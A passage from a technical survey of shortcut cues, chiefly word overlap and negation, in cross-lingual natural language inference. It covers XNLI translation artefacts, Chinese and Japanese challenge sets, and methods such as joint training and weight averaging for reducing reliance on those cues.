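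To build *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) used the MNLI procedure to collect 7,500 English pairs, with three hypotheses for each of 2,500 premises. Professional translators then translated the premises and hypotheses separately, so that nothing from the premise could be added to the hypothesis. Each pair kept its English label.

Single-word cues survived translation well. In all 15 languages, "no", "not", "never" or a translation of one of them is among the two strongest cues for contradiction. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is more easily lost, because a shared word remains shared only if it is translated the same way in both sentences.

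In an invented example, the premise is "The boy bought a red car" and the hypothesis is "The boy bought a car". All five words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In Spanish, the premise might become "El chico compró un coche rojo" and the hypothesis "El niño compró un auto". Both translations are correct and the premise still entails the hypothesis, but only three of the five words match. BERT learns in English that high overlap favours entailment and low overlap counts against it. For a model that has learned this, the Spanish pair provides weaker evidence of entailment.

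### Training on translated text

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, reasoned that if a mismatch between original training text and translated test text lowers accuracy, training on translated text should raise it. They fine-tuned the large version of XLM-R on three kinds of MNLI data:

- The original data are the English pairs as the crowd workers wrote them.
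- For the back-translated data, software translated every sentence into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English, which changed much of the wording.
- For the machine-translated data, software translated every sentence into Spanish or Finnish and left it there.

The software translated premises and hypotheses independently and chose words partly at random, so a word shared by a premise and its hypothesis could easily be translated differently in each. A sentence that occurred in several pairs was translated the same way each time, so the translated sets contained no more distinct sentences than the original, and extra data could not explain a gain.

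XLM-R averaged 81.0% on the XNLI development sets in 15 languages when trained on the original pairs. Training on pairs machine-translated into Finnish raised the average to 83.4%, and the other three translated versions gave between 82.9% and 83.2%. Finnish is not one of XNLI's languages, so the gain did not come from training on a tested language. Accuracy in English barely changed, so the gap between English and the average of the other 14 languages shrank from 10.0 points to 7.3.

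Artetxe and colleagues also tested XLM-R on XNLI pairs machine-translated back into English. Surprisingly, the model scored higher after training on machine-translated Finnish (80.5%) than after training on original English (77.9%). On this test, using translated training text mattered more than training in the language of the test.

### Better on one stress test, worse on another

To find out how the models differed, Artetxe and colleagues ran them on English test sets from Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. Each set targets one weakness. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy after training on the original data, on English back-translated through Finnish, and on machine-translated Finnish:

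| Test | Construction | Original | Back-translated | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 67.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 61.2% | 64.6% | 68.5% |
| Antonyms | One word replaced with its opposite | 78.4% | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| Numbers | A quantity changed, or "more than" or "less than" put before it | 56.8% | 51.7% | 50.3% |

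Despite its name, the first test lowers the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. It adds words to the hypothesis that are true whatever the premise, so the label stays the same. The gain of more than ten points means the model became less easily distracted by words the premise lacks. HANS tests the opposite error, answering "entailment" because every hypothesis word occurs in the premise, but Artetxe and colleagues did not use it.

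The antonym test consists of pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", all labelled as contradictions. Accuracy fell by 14 points with Finnish training and by 18 with back-translation, probably because words that differ between separately translated sentences are often translations of the same original word. A model trained on such pairs learns to ignore small differences, including those that reverse the meaning. Translation errors in the training data may also have contributed. Training on machine-translated MNLI, in Chinese for instance, may therefore make a model less reliant on word overlap but worse at recognising antonyms.

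### Too few answers of "entailment"

If translation weakens an overlap cue, a model should answer "entailment" too rarely on translated pairs. A third of the XNLI pairs in every language are entailments. XLM-R trained on the original data answered "entailment" for 32.4% of the English pairs but for an average of only 27.0% in the other languages, where it answered "neutral" too often (37.8%). In a development set of 2,490 pairs, the 27.0% average means about 160 too few "entailment" answers per language.

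Training on back-translated English, which contains no other language, raised the share of "entailment" predictions outside English to 33.1%. Unfamiliarity with a language therefore probably does not fully explain the model's "neutral" predictions. The same training raised the "entailment" share by only 1.9 points in English, so the model had not just become more likely to predict "entailment" everywhere.

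Artetxe and colleagues then measured how much accuracy this bias costs. They added a constant *b* to the classifier's score *s* for each label,

ŷ = argmax_y ( s_y + b_y ),

and adjusted the three constants for each language until every label came up as often as it should. Nothing else in the model changed. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, from 81.0% to 82.4%. They acknowledge that this is a form of cheating, since they set the constants using the data on which they measured the result. The same correction added only 0.4 points to the model trained on Finnish, which ended at 83.8%. The distance between the two models therefore narrowed from 2.4 points to 1.4. The bias against "entailment" explains some of the benefit of translated training, but more than half remains.

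This simple correction gains 1.4 points, so a few-shot gain of about that size on XNLI, such as mBERT's average of 1.2 points, could come from rebalancing the labels without the model getting any better at inference.

Artetxe and colleagues inferred the loss of overlap from how the translators worked and how the models behaved, without counting the shared words in XNLI's translations. Question answering offers a rough check, because the translators of two question-answering test sets saw each question together with the text that answers it and could keep the wording consistent. On these sets, translated training data made little difference to XLM-R in the target languages. On one of them, its average F1 went from 72.7 to at most 72.9. This fits the explanation, though question answering differs from inference in many other ways.

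### A test set written in Spanish

The best control is a test set that nobody translated. Artetxe and colleagues collected premises from five Spanish websites, including a newspaper and a literature blog, and asked native speakers to write the hypotheses. They then had professionals translate the resulting 2,490 pairs into English. XLM-R scored as follows:

| Training data | Spanish, as written | The same pairs in English |
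|---|---|---|
| Original English | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| Back-translated through Spanish | 81.4% | 78.6% |
| Back-translated through Finnish | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 81.1% | 78.3% |

In the Spanish column, the differences are barely larger than the variation of about 0.3 points between training runs. In the English column, all four translated versions improve results by about a point. The benefit therefore depends on whether the test pairs are translations, even when they are translated into English.

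In the first row, a model trained with only English labels scored 3.5 points higher on the Spanish pairs than on their English translations. Some of the gap may come from pairs whose meaning changed in translation, but the result is hard to explain if language is the main obstacle.

### What the gap between languages measures

These experiments show that part of the gap between a model's English score and its Spanish or Urdu score on XNLI arises because translation weakened the word-overlap cue. Researchers commonly interpret the gap as the loss in moving between languages. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that XLM-R transfers better than its XNLI scores suggest.

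They acknowledge in a footnote that one could argue that the artefact lies in the original English data, where entailed hypotheses repeat the premise more than they need to, and that translation merely reduces it. On that reading, the overlap cue inflates the English score, and the scores in other languages are closer to the model's real ability. Either way, the difference between the scores is a poor measure of how well the model handles the other language.

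Outright translation errors widen the gap further. Conneau and colleagues checked for these by having bilingual annotators label 100 pairs in English and 100 in French. The annotators recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, which suggested that little meaning had been lost in translation. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, repeated the check with native speakers and 200 pairs per language. Agreement with the original labels was 90.5% in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. In one Urdu pair, "a pretty scary day" had been translated as a beautiful day, so it no longer contradicted the hypothesis that the day was relaxing. XLM-R answered "neutral", which counted as an error because the pair was still labeled a contradiction.

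Agrawal and colleagues estimate that better translations would reduce the gap between English and the other languages from about 7 points to 2.7. This is too optimistic, because their improved test data had been translated from English into each language and back, so the model was tested on English text. When they left the machine translations in the target languages, XLM-R averaged 84.7%, which is 4.5 points below its 89.2% in English. It averaged 81.7% on the human translations. Even this comparison mixes two effects, since software that translates a word the same way each time preserves word overlap as well as meaning.

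Recent work on translated tests mostly concerns large generative models and multiple-choice questions, where word overlap between two sentences is not the issue. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) had a language model rewrite questions translated into Chinese so that they read more naturally. This changed accuracy by about ten points on questions with strong traces of English and by less than two on the others. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared 29 models on translated and native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Model rankings on the two kinds of test were similar where both covered school and university subjects, but much less similar for facts about Sweden.

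### Native and translated Basque

*XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) extends XNLI to Basque with three test sets that separate several of these effects. The first is raw machine translation, and the second is the same text after professionals corrected it. For the third, Basque speakers wrote 621 new pairs based on recent news, with instructions to avoid known artefacts such as using a negation for every contradiction.

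They also measured the overlap in each pair by comparing how often each word appeared in the two sentences, giving rare words more weight. In both translated versions, entailed hypotheses still overlapped most with their premises, so translation may weaken the overlap cue but does not remove it. In the native set, contradictions overlapped with their premises about as much as entailments did.

XLM-R-large, trained on English, scored 81.1% on the corrected translation, 75.4% on the raw one and 73.8% on the native set. The native score is lower partly because the native pairs contain fewer cues, but those pairs also mention Basque films and places that the model may not know. When XLM-R was trained on machine-translated Basque, its F1 for entailment was 12 points lower on the native set than on the corrected translation, while its F1 for the other two labels was only about 7 points lower. A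 model that uses overlap to recognise entailment would show this pattern, because overlap no longer separates entailments from contradictions in the native set.

Heredia and colleagues also trained the smaller XLM-R on the original English MNLI and on machine translations of it into 14 other languages. Twelve of the 14 translated versions beat the original English on raw machine-translated Basque, six did on the corrected translation, and none did on native Basque, although Spanish came within 0.3 points. This pattern would be expected if translated training data mainly help with translated tests, and it agrees with the Spanish experiment.

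Training on machine-translated Basque instead of English, however, raised XLM-R-large's score by 2.7 points on the corrected translation and 2.6 points on the native set. The native gain is only 16 more correct pairs, but it may be real, because XLM-R was pretrained on little Basque and could benefit from training in the language. XLM-R already handles Spanish well, so training in Spanish could not help as much.

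*BERnaT* (2025), which presents new Basque encoders, uses the native set as the standard inference test alongside versions in three dialects.

### Training on mixed-language text

If separate translation weakens the overlap cue by accident, a developer could also weaken it on purpose. An earlier method allowed the premise and hypothesis of a training pair to be in different languages, and Artetxe and colleagues suggest that it worked because this weakened the cue. Its inventors had instead credited the extra variety of the data.

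Tests of generative models on such mixed pairs have been inconclusive. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixing languages sometimes raised accuracy, but most of the models tested scored close to the one third expected from guessing. One of the larger gains, from 17.0% to 32.9%, still left the model no better than chance.

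In *Relevant for the Right Reasons?*, Mao, Plank and Litschko (2025) offer better evidence by studying rerankers, which sort search results by how well they answer a query. A reranker can go wrong by preferring passages that merely repeat the query's words. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model, on a million examples in English. In other runs, they replaced about half the words with words from other languages, either in the queries alone or in both queries and passages, so that each query had fewer words in common with its passage.

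Mao and colleagues then gave the models 200 English queries, each with a relevant passage that shared no keywords with the query and an irrelevant one that did. The model trained on English chose the irrelevant passage 62 times, compared with 20 times for the model trained on mixed-language queries and 11 for the model trained on mixed-language queries and passages. To check whether the shared keywords were responsible, they rewrote the irrelevant passages without them. This corrected half of the English-trained model's errors, so the other half had some other cause.

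Llama made no errors on these queries before fine-tuning, so training on English search data had created the weakness. Mixing languages reduced it but also lowered performance on searches within one language. The average score on those searches (which is higher the nearer the top a relevant passage appears, with a maximum of 100) was 62.7 after English training and 59.3 after fully mixed training. On searches between two languages, fully mixed training scored only 0.7 points higher than English training, and mixing the queries alone scored 2.5 points lower. GPT-5 wrote the 200 test cases, all in English, so they can't show how far the rerankers rely on shared words when the query and the passage are in different languages.

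## Chinese HANS and challenge tests in other languages

Translation can weaken the overlap cue in test data, but a model that learned the cue in English may still apply it whenever the two sentences of a Chinese or Japanese pair share the same words. Testing for this requires challenge sets in languages other than English, which several groups have built since 2020. In all but one study, which prompted generative models, they fine-tuned models on full datasets of about 5,000 to more than a million examples. Their results show which cues carry over between languages, but not the effect of further training on a few target-language examples.

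### An overlap test written in Chinese

*Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* presents Chinese HANS, a counterpart to the English challenge set. The researchers started from OCNLI, a set of about 50,000 inference pairs for which Chinese speakers wrote hypotheses following the MNLI procedure. They extracted the pairs that fit the overlap rule or the subsequence rule, and 79.5% of these were entailments, so OCNLI contains the same cue as MNLI. But OCNLI has 292 exceptions, more than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues counted in MNLI, which is nearly eight times as large.

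The researchers then wrote 29 templates for the overlap rule and 11 for the subsequence rule, and filled them from a vocabulary of 263 words. One pair has the premise "We left the bank clerk in the cinema" and the hypothesis "The bank clerk left us in the cinema". After removing duplicates, they had 1,941 pairs, of which 541 are entailments and 1,400 are not. A model that never answered "entailment" would get 72% right, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance. People got 98% of a sample right.

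The table shows the accuracy of XLM-R-large, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI in English (390,000 pairs) | 100% | 53.89% |
| MNLI and three other English datasets (1.3 million) | 100% | 57.80% |
| MNLI machine-translated into Chinese (390,000) | 99.96% | 41.42% |
| OCNLI (50,000) | 99.89% | 47.11% |
| The four English datasets and OCNLI | 100% | 70.63% |
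| The four English datasets and machine-translated MNLI | 99.93% | 41.89% |

The 41.89% in the last row is probably a misprint, because the paper's overall score of 66.90% for this model would require about 54.1% on the non-entailed pairs. Both figures are below the 57.80% the model scored without the translated data.

### The overlap rule transfers, and so does some resistance to it

After training on English alone, XLM-R labelled every Chinese entailment pair correctly, but it also labelled 42% of the non-entailment pairs as entailment. The overlap rule predicts errors in this direction. Because XLM-R had no Chinese training labels, it must have learned the rule from the English data.

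But XLM-R got more than half of the non-entailed pairs right, whereas a model that followed the rule strictly would have got them all wrong. XLM-R also missed none of the entailed pairs, so it can't have got the others right by avoiding the answer "entailment". Some ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart had therefore transferred as well.

The researchers also ran their models on English HANS, which makes it possible to estimate how much of this ability was lost on the way. Assuming that the model trained on all four English datasets got practically every entailed pair right, its scores imply the following accuracy on the others:

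| Non-entailed pairs | English HANS | Chinese HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule | about 91% | about 68% |
| Subsequence rule | about 26% | about 34% |

XLM-R handled most English exceptions to the overlap rule, and much of this ability transferred to Chinese. It did poorly on exceptions to the subsequence rule in both languages. The comparison is rough because the English and Chinese templates differ. One Chinese subsequence example has the premise "Who told you that all lawyers wear suits" and the hypothesis "All lawyers wear suits". To get this right, a model has to recognise a rhetorical question, which is a different skill from working out who did what to whom.

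A test of four-character Chinese idioms gives further evidence of resistance to word matching. One idiom literally describes hitting the grass and startling a snake, and means that a careless act alerts an enemy. The correct hypothesis restates this meaning, while a wrong one mentions snakes. A model that matched words would choose the wrong hypothesis, but the English-trained XLM-R scored 74.3% on the test, compared with 68.0% for the best Chinese encoder trained on Chinese data.

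The overlap rule also transfers from Chinese to English. XLM-R trained only on OCNLI correctly classified 98.39% of the entailed pairs in English HANS but 30.35% of the non-entailed pairs. It may rely on the rule more because its training set is smaller.

### Native and machine-translated training data

A model trained on the Chinese translation of MNLI was 12 points less accurate on the non-entailed pairs of the Chinese test than one trained on the English original, even though both training sets contain the same pairs and the translation matches the test's language. It was also 12 points less accurate on the non-entailed pairs of English HANS (38.53% against 50.76%), so the translated data left the model more dependent on the overlap rule in both languages.

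This may be because MNLI's premises and hypotheses were translated separately. A pair that loses a shared word in translation no longer contradicts the rule. OCNLI has many more exceptions for its size, and they were written in Chinese. This could be why adding 50,000 native pairs to the English data helped so much, but those pairs also gave the model practice in natural Chinese, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

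These results also refine what Artetxe and colleagues found with Finnish and Spanish translations. On the English stress test that adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, training on the Chinese translation raised XLM-R's accuracy from 65.1% to 71.6%. On English antonyms, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 65.1%. Accuracy on a Chinese antonym test similarly fell from 80.4% after training on the four English datasets to 66.2% after adding the translated pairs. Training on machine-translated data therefore makes a model less likely to err when the hypothesis contains words that the premise lacks, but more likely to predict entailment when all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

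### Japanese particles

*Assessing the Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models* (Yanaka and Mineshima, 2021) used JaNLI, a Japanese challenge set modelled on HANS. It has 14,400 sentence pairs, half of them entailments, from 144 templates. The set includes sentences whose meaning changes when their particles are swapped. Japanese word order is fairly free because particles after each noun mark its role, with "ga" marking the subject and "o" the object. Swapping the two in "rider-ga surfer-o rescued" makes the surfer the rescuer, though the nouns, the verb and their order stay the same.

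Some templates use sentences that mislead a reader at first. In Japanese word order, "The child chased the running cat" is "child-ga running cat-o chased". On its own, "child-ga running" means "The child is running", which the premise does not entail. A model that follows the subsequence rule will wrongly predict entailment.

Yanaka and Mineshima fine-tuned mBERT on 533,000 SNLI pairs machine-translated into Japanese. mBERT scored 94.6% on ordinary test pairs and 49.7% on JaNLI. In each of JaNLI's five patterns of overlap, it classified between 97% and 99% of the entailed pairs correctly, but no more than 2% of the others. Native speakers averaged 94.0% on a sample of JaNLI pairs.

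A BERT pretrained only on Japanese did almost as badly, at 50.4%, so the failure is not limited to multilingual encoders. All the inference examples were in Japanese, so the result can't show whether the rule transfers from English. But it shows that machine translation into a very different language preserves enough of the overlap cue for a model to learn it.

XLM-R's much better result in Chinese doesn't show that Japanese is harder, because the models and training data also differ. XLM-R-large is a bigger network with more pretraining text, and Bandel and colleagues found a similarly wide gap between BERT-base and RoBERTa-large in English.

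Yanaka and Mineshima also mixed 700 JaNLI pairs into the training data. This raised the Japanese BERT's accuracy to 72.3% when the rest of the data was machine-translated, and to 89.3% when it was about 5,000 pairs translated by experts. mBERT reached only 56% to 57% with either set. After training on the machine-translated and JaNLI pairs, its accuracy on entailed pairs fell to about 28%, while its accuracy on most of the non-entailed patterns rose to about 80%. It had mainly switched from nearly always answering "entailment" to usually giving another answer, and the results varied greatly between runs.

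In *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, Yanaka and Mineshima (2022) reordered phrases in some sentences, which preserves the meaning in Japanese, and swapped particles in others, which changes it. They report that Japanese and multilingual models were largely insensitive to both changes.

### Removing "not" in five languages

Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, tested whether a negation cue transfers to other languages in mBERT fine-tuned on English MNLI. They took XNLI pairs containing a negation in English, German, French, Bulgarian and Chinese, removed the negation, corrected the grammar by hand and labelled each new pair. They discarded pairs whose translation no longer matched the original label.

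Removing a negation doesn't always change the label. "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs" entails that the rabbis saw the signs, and it still does without "not". If a model gets such a pair right with the negation and wrong without it, the word was probably influencing its answer when it should not have. Hartmann and colleagues measured how often this happened:

loss = 1 − (pairs right both with and without the negation) / (pairs right with the negation)

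The loss on contradictions that should have remained contradictions was larger in all four other languages than in English, while the loss on neutral pairs was about the same in every language. mBERT had probably learned in English that negation goes with contradiction and applied this to the other languages, where it had perhaps learned less that could correct the association. If it were simply less stable outside English, the loss on neutral pairs should have been larger there too.

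The table covers pairs whose label should change when the negation is removed. It shows how often mBERT gave the right new answer, among pairs it had originally got right and that had no negation left:

| Correct change of label | English | French | German | Bulgarian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 71.5% | 71.4% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 41.0% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 54.5% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
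| Entailment to contradiction | 65.0% | 58.8% | 57.1% | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 42.9% | 14.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 26.9% |

In the last two rows, mBERT has to recognise contradictions that contain no negation. A model that relies on negation to identify contradictions would often miss these, and mBERT missed them more often in other languages than in English. The last row is weak evidence, though, because some of its percentages appear to come from 15 pairs or fewer.

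These results make it more plausible that mBERT's response to "nicht" in the German review of the watch began with English training rather than with the five German reviews, although rating reviews is a different task from inference.

A larger encoder may depend less on negation. For another Chinese test, the Chinese HANS team wrote 25 pairs of irrelevant true statements, one with a negation and one without, and added them to existing inference pairs. XLM-R-large, trained on English MNLI, scored about 76% when the statement was in the premise and about 55% when it was in the hypothesis. Whether the statement contained a negation changed the score by at most about half a point, so unfamiliar words in the hypothesis mattered far more here than negation.

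### Choosing a cause without the premise

The answer options of a multiple-choice test can also contain cues. Niven and Kao exposed such cues in English by hiding the claim and the reason, and Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to a test of cause and effect in *XCOPA*. They had translators translate the English COPA questions into 11 languages. Each item has a premise, a question asking for its cause or its result, and two options. For example, one premise is "The girl found a bug in her cereal", and the options are that she poured milk in the bowl and that she lost her appetite.

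They trained XLM-R-large in English, on 33,000 questions about social situations and 400 from COPA, then tested it with the premise hidden, with the question hidden, and with everything visible. Guessing gives 50%:

| Language | Premise hidden | Question hidden | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 56.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| Tamil | 60.2% | 64.4% | 73.0% |
| Thai | 60.6% | 70.2% | 72.8% |
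| Turkish | 58.8% | 69.2% | 74.4% |
| Vietnamese | 60.2% | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| Chinese | 63.2% | 70.8% | 78.6% |

Ponti and colleagues conclude that accuracy without the premise is not much better than chance and that solving the test requires all parts of the input. But with 500 items per language, the Chinese score of 63.2% is nearly six standard errors above 50%. XLM-R scored 63.0% in English with the premise hidden, so whatever it extracted from the English options worked about as well in Chinese. This is not necessarily a shortcut, because one option may describe a more common event.

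Hiding the question changed the Italian score by only one item and lowered the Thai score by less than three points. Without the question, the input doesn't show whether the answer should be a cause or a result. The model may be choosing the option it associates more closely with the premise, which isn't causal reasoning but is usually enough to answer these items correctly.

### Japanese comparatives and large generative models

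In *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) tested generative models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. They wrote 4,304 problems from templates and gave them to GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1, some with extra training on Japanese text. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

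The models often answered "yes" when asked whether "Taro is heavier than Hanako" entails "Taro is heavy". It doesn't, since both could be light. Mikami and colleagues suggest that the shared words may have misled the models, as word overlap misleads fine-tuned encoders.

Other errors in the same study count against word overlap as a general explanation. The Japanese expression "izyoo-ni", one way to say "heavier than", implies that the person used for comparison is heavy too. A premise that uses it to say someone is heavier than Hanako therefore entails "Hanako is heavy" and contains every word of that hypothesis. A model guided by overlap would answer correctly, but GPT-4o got only 4.9% of such problems right, even with a solved example from the same template in the prompt.

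Interference from English could explain another error. In English, "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo" can mean that Taro is heavier than both. The corresponding Japanese sentence means that he is heavier than one of them, without specifying which. Llama and its Japanese version tended to answer that Taro is heavier than Jiro, which would be right under the English reading. Overlap would produce the same answer, so these problems can't separate the two explanations.

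### Article length in Urdu

Haroon's 2026 study of fake news concerns article length, a cue that doesn't depend on particular words. Haroon trained XLM-R on an Urdu collection whose fake articles were 3.4 times as long as the real ones, and the model then labelled almost every article in a second Urdu collection as fake. When trained instead on the second collection, where fake and real articles were similar in length, XLM-R reached an F1 of 0.771 on the first collection, compared with 0.954 on held-out articles from the collection it was trained on.

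To measure the effect of length, Haroon cut every article in the first collection to at most 50 words and retrained the model. Its F1 on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. But many fake articles would have been exactly 50 words long after the cut, while many real ones were shorter, so the model could still have used length. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much length matters.

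XLM-R failed similarly when transferring between two English collections. After training on one, it correctly classified 50.0% of the articles in the other, the same as guessing. Haroon attributes this partly to article length, but the software passed only the first 256 tokens of each article to the model, and articles in both collections averaged far more than that. The habits of particular publishers are a more likely cause, since every real article in the second collection came from Reuters.

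Each of these experiments used the same language for training and testing, so they don't show whether a length cue transfers between languages. It probably would, because a model can recognise a long article without knowing its vocabulary. The Urdu result could be checked more directly by shortening the articles in the second collection to about 35 words and seeing whether the model then labels them as real.

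## Attempts to reduce reliance on word cues

Researchers who study few-shot transfer have changed which target-language examples a model trains on, or how it trains on them, and have mostly measured ordinary accuracy. Researchers who study shortcuts have instead changed how a model trains on English and tested it on the challenge sets HANS and PAWS. A remedy for the problem that Zhao and colleagues describe would have to let a model trained on a handful of German or Swahili examples do well on a challenge set in the same language.

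### Training less of the network

If a bucket teaches bad word cues by changing the encoder, a simple precaution is to freeze the encoder. Zhao and colleagues did this with reviews and trained only the parts on top, which are the classifier and a small layer below it that processes the summary vector. The table shows mean accuracy with eight examples per rating:

| What the target-language examples train | German | French | Chinese |
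|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 49.62% | 47.30% | 40.40% |
| The whole network | 53.32% | 51.23% | 46.40% |
| The English-trained classifier and the layer below | 53.17% | 49.97% | 44.42% |
| The English-trained classifier only | 52.58% | 49.05% | 43.34% |
| A new classifier and the layer below | 49.46% | 47.77% | 42.07% |
| A new cosine classifier and the layer below | 45.85% | 44.41% | 38.31% |

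A cosine classifier ignores the length of the summary vector *x* and compares only its direction with that of each label's weights:

score(i) = 10 · (x · wᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖wᵢ‖)

The method had worked well in image recognition with few examples, but here it did worse than zero-shot transfer in four of the five languages. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the method's random starting weights, which cannot be trained properly on a few reviews. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary new classifier also started from random weights and scored two to four points higher.

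Training the whole network gave the best accuracy in every language, though its lead over the best frozen version was tiny in German and two points in Chinese. The test reviews resembled the few-shot training reviews. A frozen encoder can't become more responsive to "nicht", so it might score two points lower on ordinary reviews but higher on reviews where the cue misleads. Kumar and colleagues found a similar reversal with images. Utama and colleagues used a less drastic restriction, penalizing weight changes, and improved HANS scores in English.

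### Training on both languages together

In the usual procedure, the English data are gone by the time the model trains on the target-language examples. Schmidt and colleagues kept them in. Starting from an English-trained XLM-R, they filled half of every batch with English examples and half with target-language ones, and minimised

L = δ · L_English + (1 − δ) · L_target, with δ = 0.5.

With only ten target-language paraphrase pairs, each pair comes up about 5,000 times during one pass over the English data. Despite the risk of severe overfitting, the results were mostly better than with a separate second stage. The table shows averages over the target languages, and training used no target-language development data to decide when to stop. The number of examples is the total across classes.

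| Task and number of examples | Zero-shot | Separate second stage | Both languages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, 10 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| PAWS-X, 500 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| AmericasNLI, 10 | 39.6 | 38.3 | 38.0 |
| AmericasNLI, 500 | 39.6 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| Entity recognition, 10 | 52.5 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, 10 | 62.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The first row is also relevant to the forty-bucket experiment. Fine-tuning on ten examples in a separate second stage lowered the PAWS-X score by 2.8 points, but the same procedure scored 84.2% when Schmidt and colleagues used target-language development data to choose when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues always chose the stopping point that way, so their near-zero changes on PAWS-X may hide a loss that a developer with only the bucket of examples would see.

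Word cues may not have caused this loss. Schmidt and colleagues did not balance their samples, so seven of ten pairs might have the same label, and a model could learn to predict that label too often. Including English pairs in every batch would counteract either problem.

Joint training should help more against chance cues in the few-shot bucket than against cues in the English data. If "nicht" occurs only in the one-star German review, the many favourable English reviews containing "not" will counter the cue, as long as the encoder treats the two words alike. In the English inference data, however, the overlap rule often gives the right label, and joint training continues to use those data. PAWS-X can't show whether joint training preserves the rule, even though its pairs are built to defeat it, because overlap is already an unreliable guide to the label in the English PAWS training data.

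Schmidt and colleagues also tried blending the vectors and labels of an English example with those of a target-language example. This did about as well as joint training, scoring 84.0% on PAWS-X with ten examples.

A second proposal from the same group needs no extra data. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *Free Lunch*, saved the model's weights θ at *k* regular intervals during training and used their average:

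θ̄ = (1/k) · Σⱼ θⱼ

Averaging the weights from different points in a training run should cancel some of the accidental variation between them. With ten examples per language, it raised natural language inference accuracy in seven indigenous languages of the Americas from 38.6% to 39.1%, a small gain compared with the standard deviation of more than two points. With five examples per language, it raised entity recognition from 67.6 to 69.1 F1. Also averaging the weights across five runs raised these scores to 39.4% and 70.3 F1.

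These are also ordinary scores, and the method could even worsen performance on HANS. Models tend to follow the overlap rule early in training and learn the exceptions late, so an average that includes early versions may rely on the rule more than the final version does.

### Choosing which examples to label

Since buckets differ so much, a developer could try to find a good one before paying for it. Jundi and Lapesa (2022), in *How to Translate Your Samples and Choose Your Shots?*, considered the case where professionals translate a few English examples into the target language. They compared five random sets of examples at each size and tried two ways of predicting which set would help most:

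- They continued training the English model on the English version of each set and measured its English accuracy.
- They trained it on a machine translation of each set and measured its accuracy in the target language.

On XNLI, both English results and machine-translated results helped predict how well a set of examples would work. The correlation between the results of machine-translated and professionally translated sets ranged from 0.61 in Urdu to 0.89 in German. With ten examples, XLM-R gained 0.36 points over zero-shot transfer from an average set, 0.71 from the set with the best English result and 0.88 from the set with the best machine-translated result. The difference between the first and last of these gains is 0.52 points, or about 26 of the 5,010 test pairs. Choosing by machine-translated results also requires labelled test pairs in the target language, which a developer short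 of labels may not have. On PAWS-X, the corresponding gains were smaller, at 0.19, 0.17 and 0.38 points.

Machine translation of the whole English training set added 3.2 points on XNLI and 3.0 on PAWS-X, compared with 1.7 and 0.8 for 1,000 professionally translated examples. Part of the XNLI gain may come from the weaker overlap cue in translated text rather than from better knowledge of the language.

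Jundi and Lapesa measured only ordinary accuracy, and choosing examples by that measure could favour sets that teach useful shortcuts. In an English example of how this might happen, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021, *Generalization in NLI*) trained RoBERTa-large on 1,024 MNLI pairs, chosen either at random or for diversity. The diverse sample seems to have raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 85% and lowered HANS accuracy from 67.8% to 57.5%, although the paper's wording leaves the order of the figures slightly unclear.

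They also selected pairs that a model found hard. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on about a quarter of the data, chosen this way, but it lost its HANS performance when they added another 13% of the data. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

### Adding counterexamples

MNLI contains few pairs that contradict the overlap rule, so the obvious remedy is to add more. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) generated such pairs automatically by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They used the original as the premise and the swapped version as the hypothesis, with the label "neutral".

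Some of the resulting examples were unnatural, and some had doubtful labels. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller presumably met the buyer. This noise did not measurably reduce BERT's accuracy on MNLI, which stayed at 84%.

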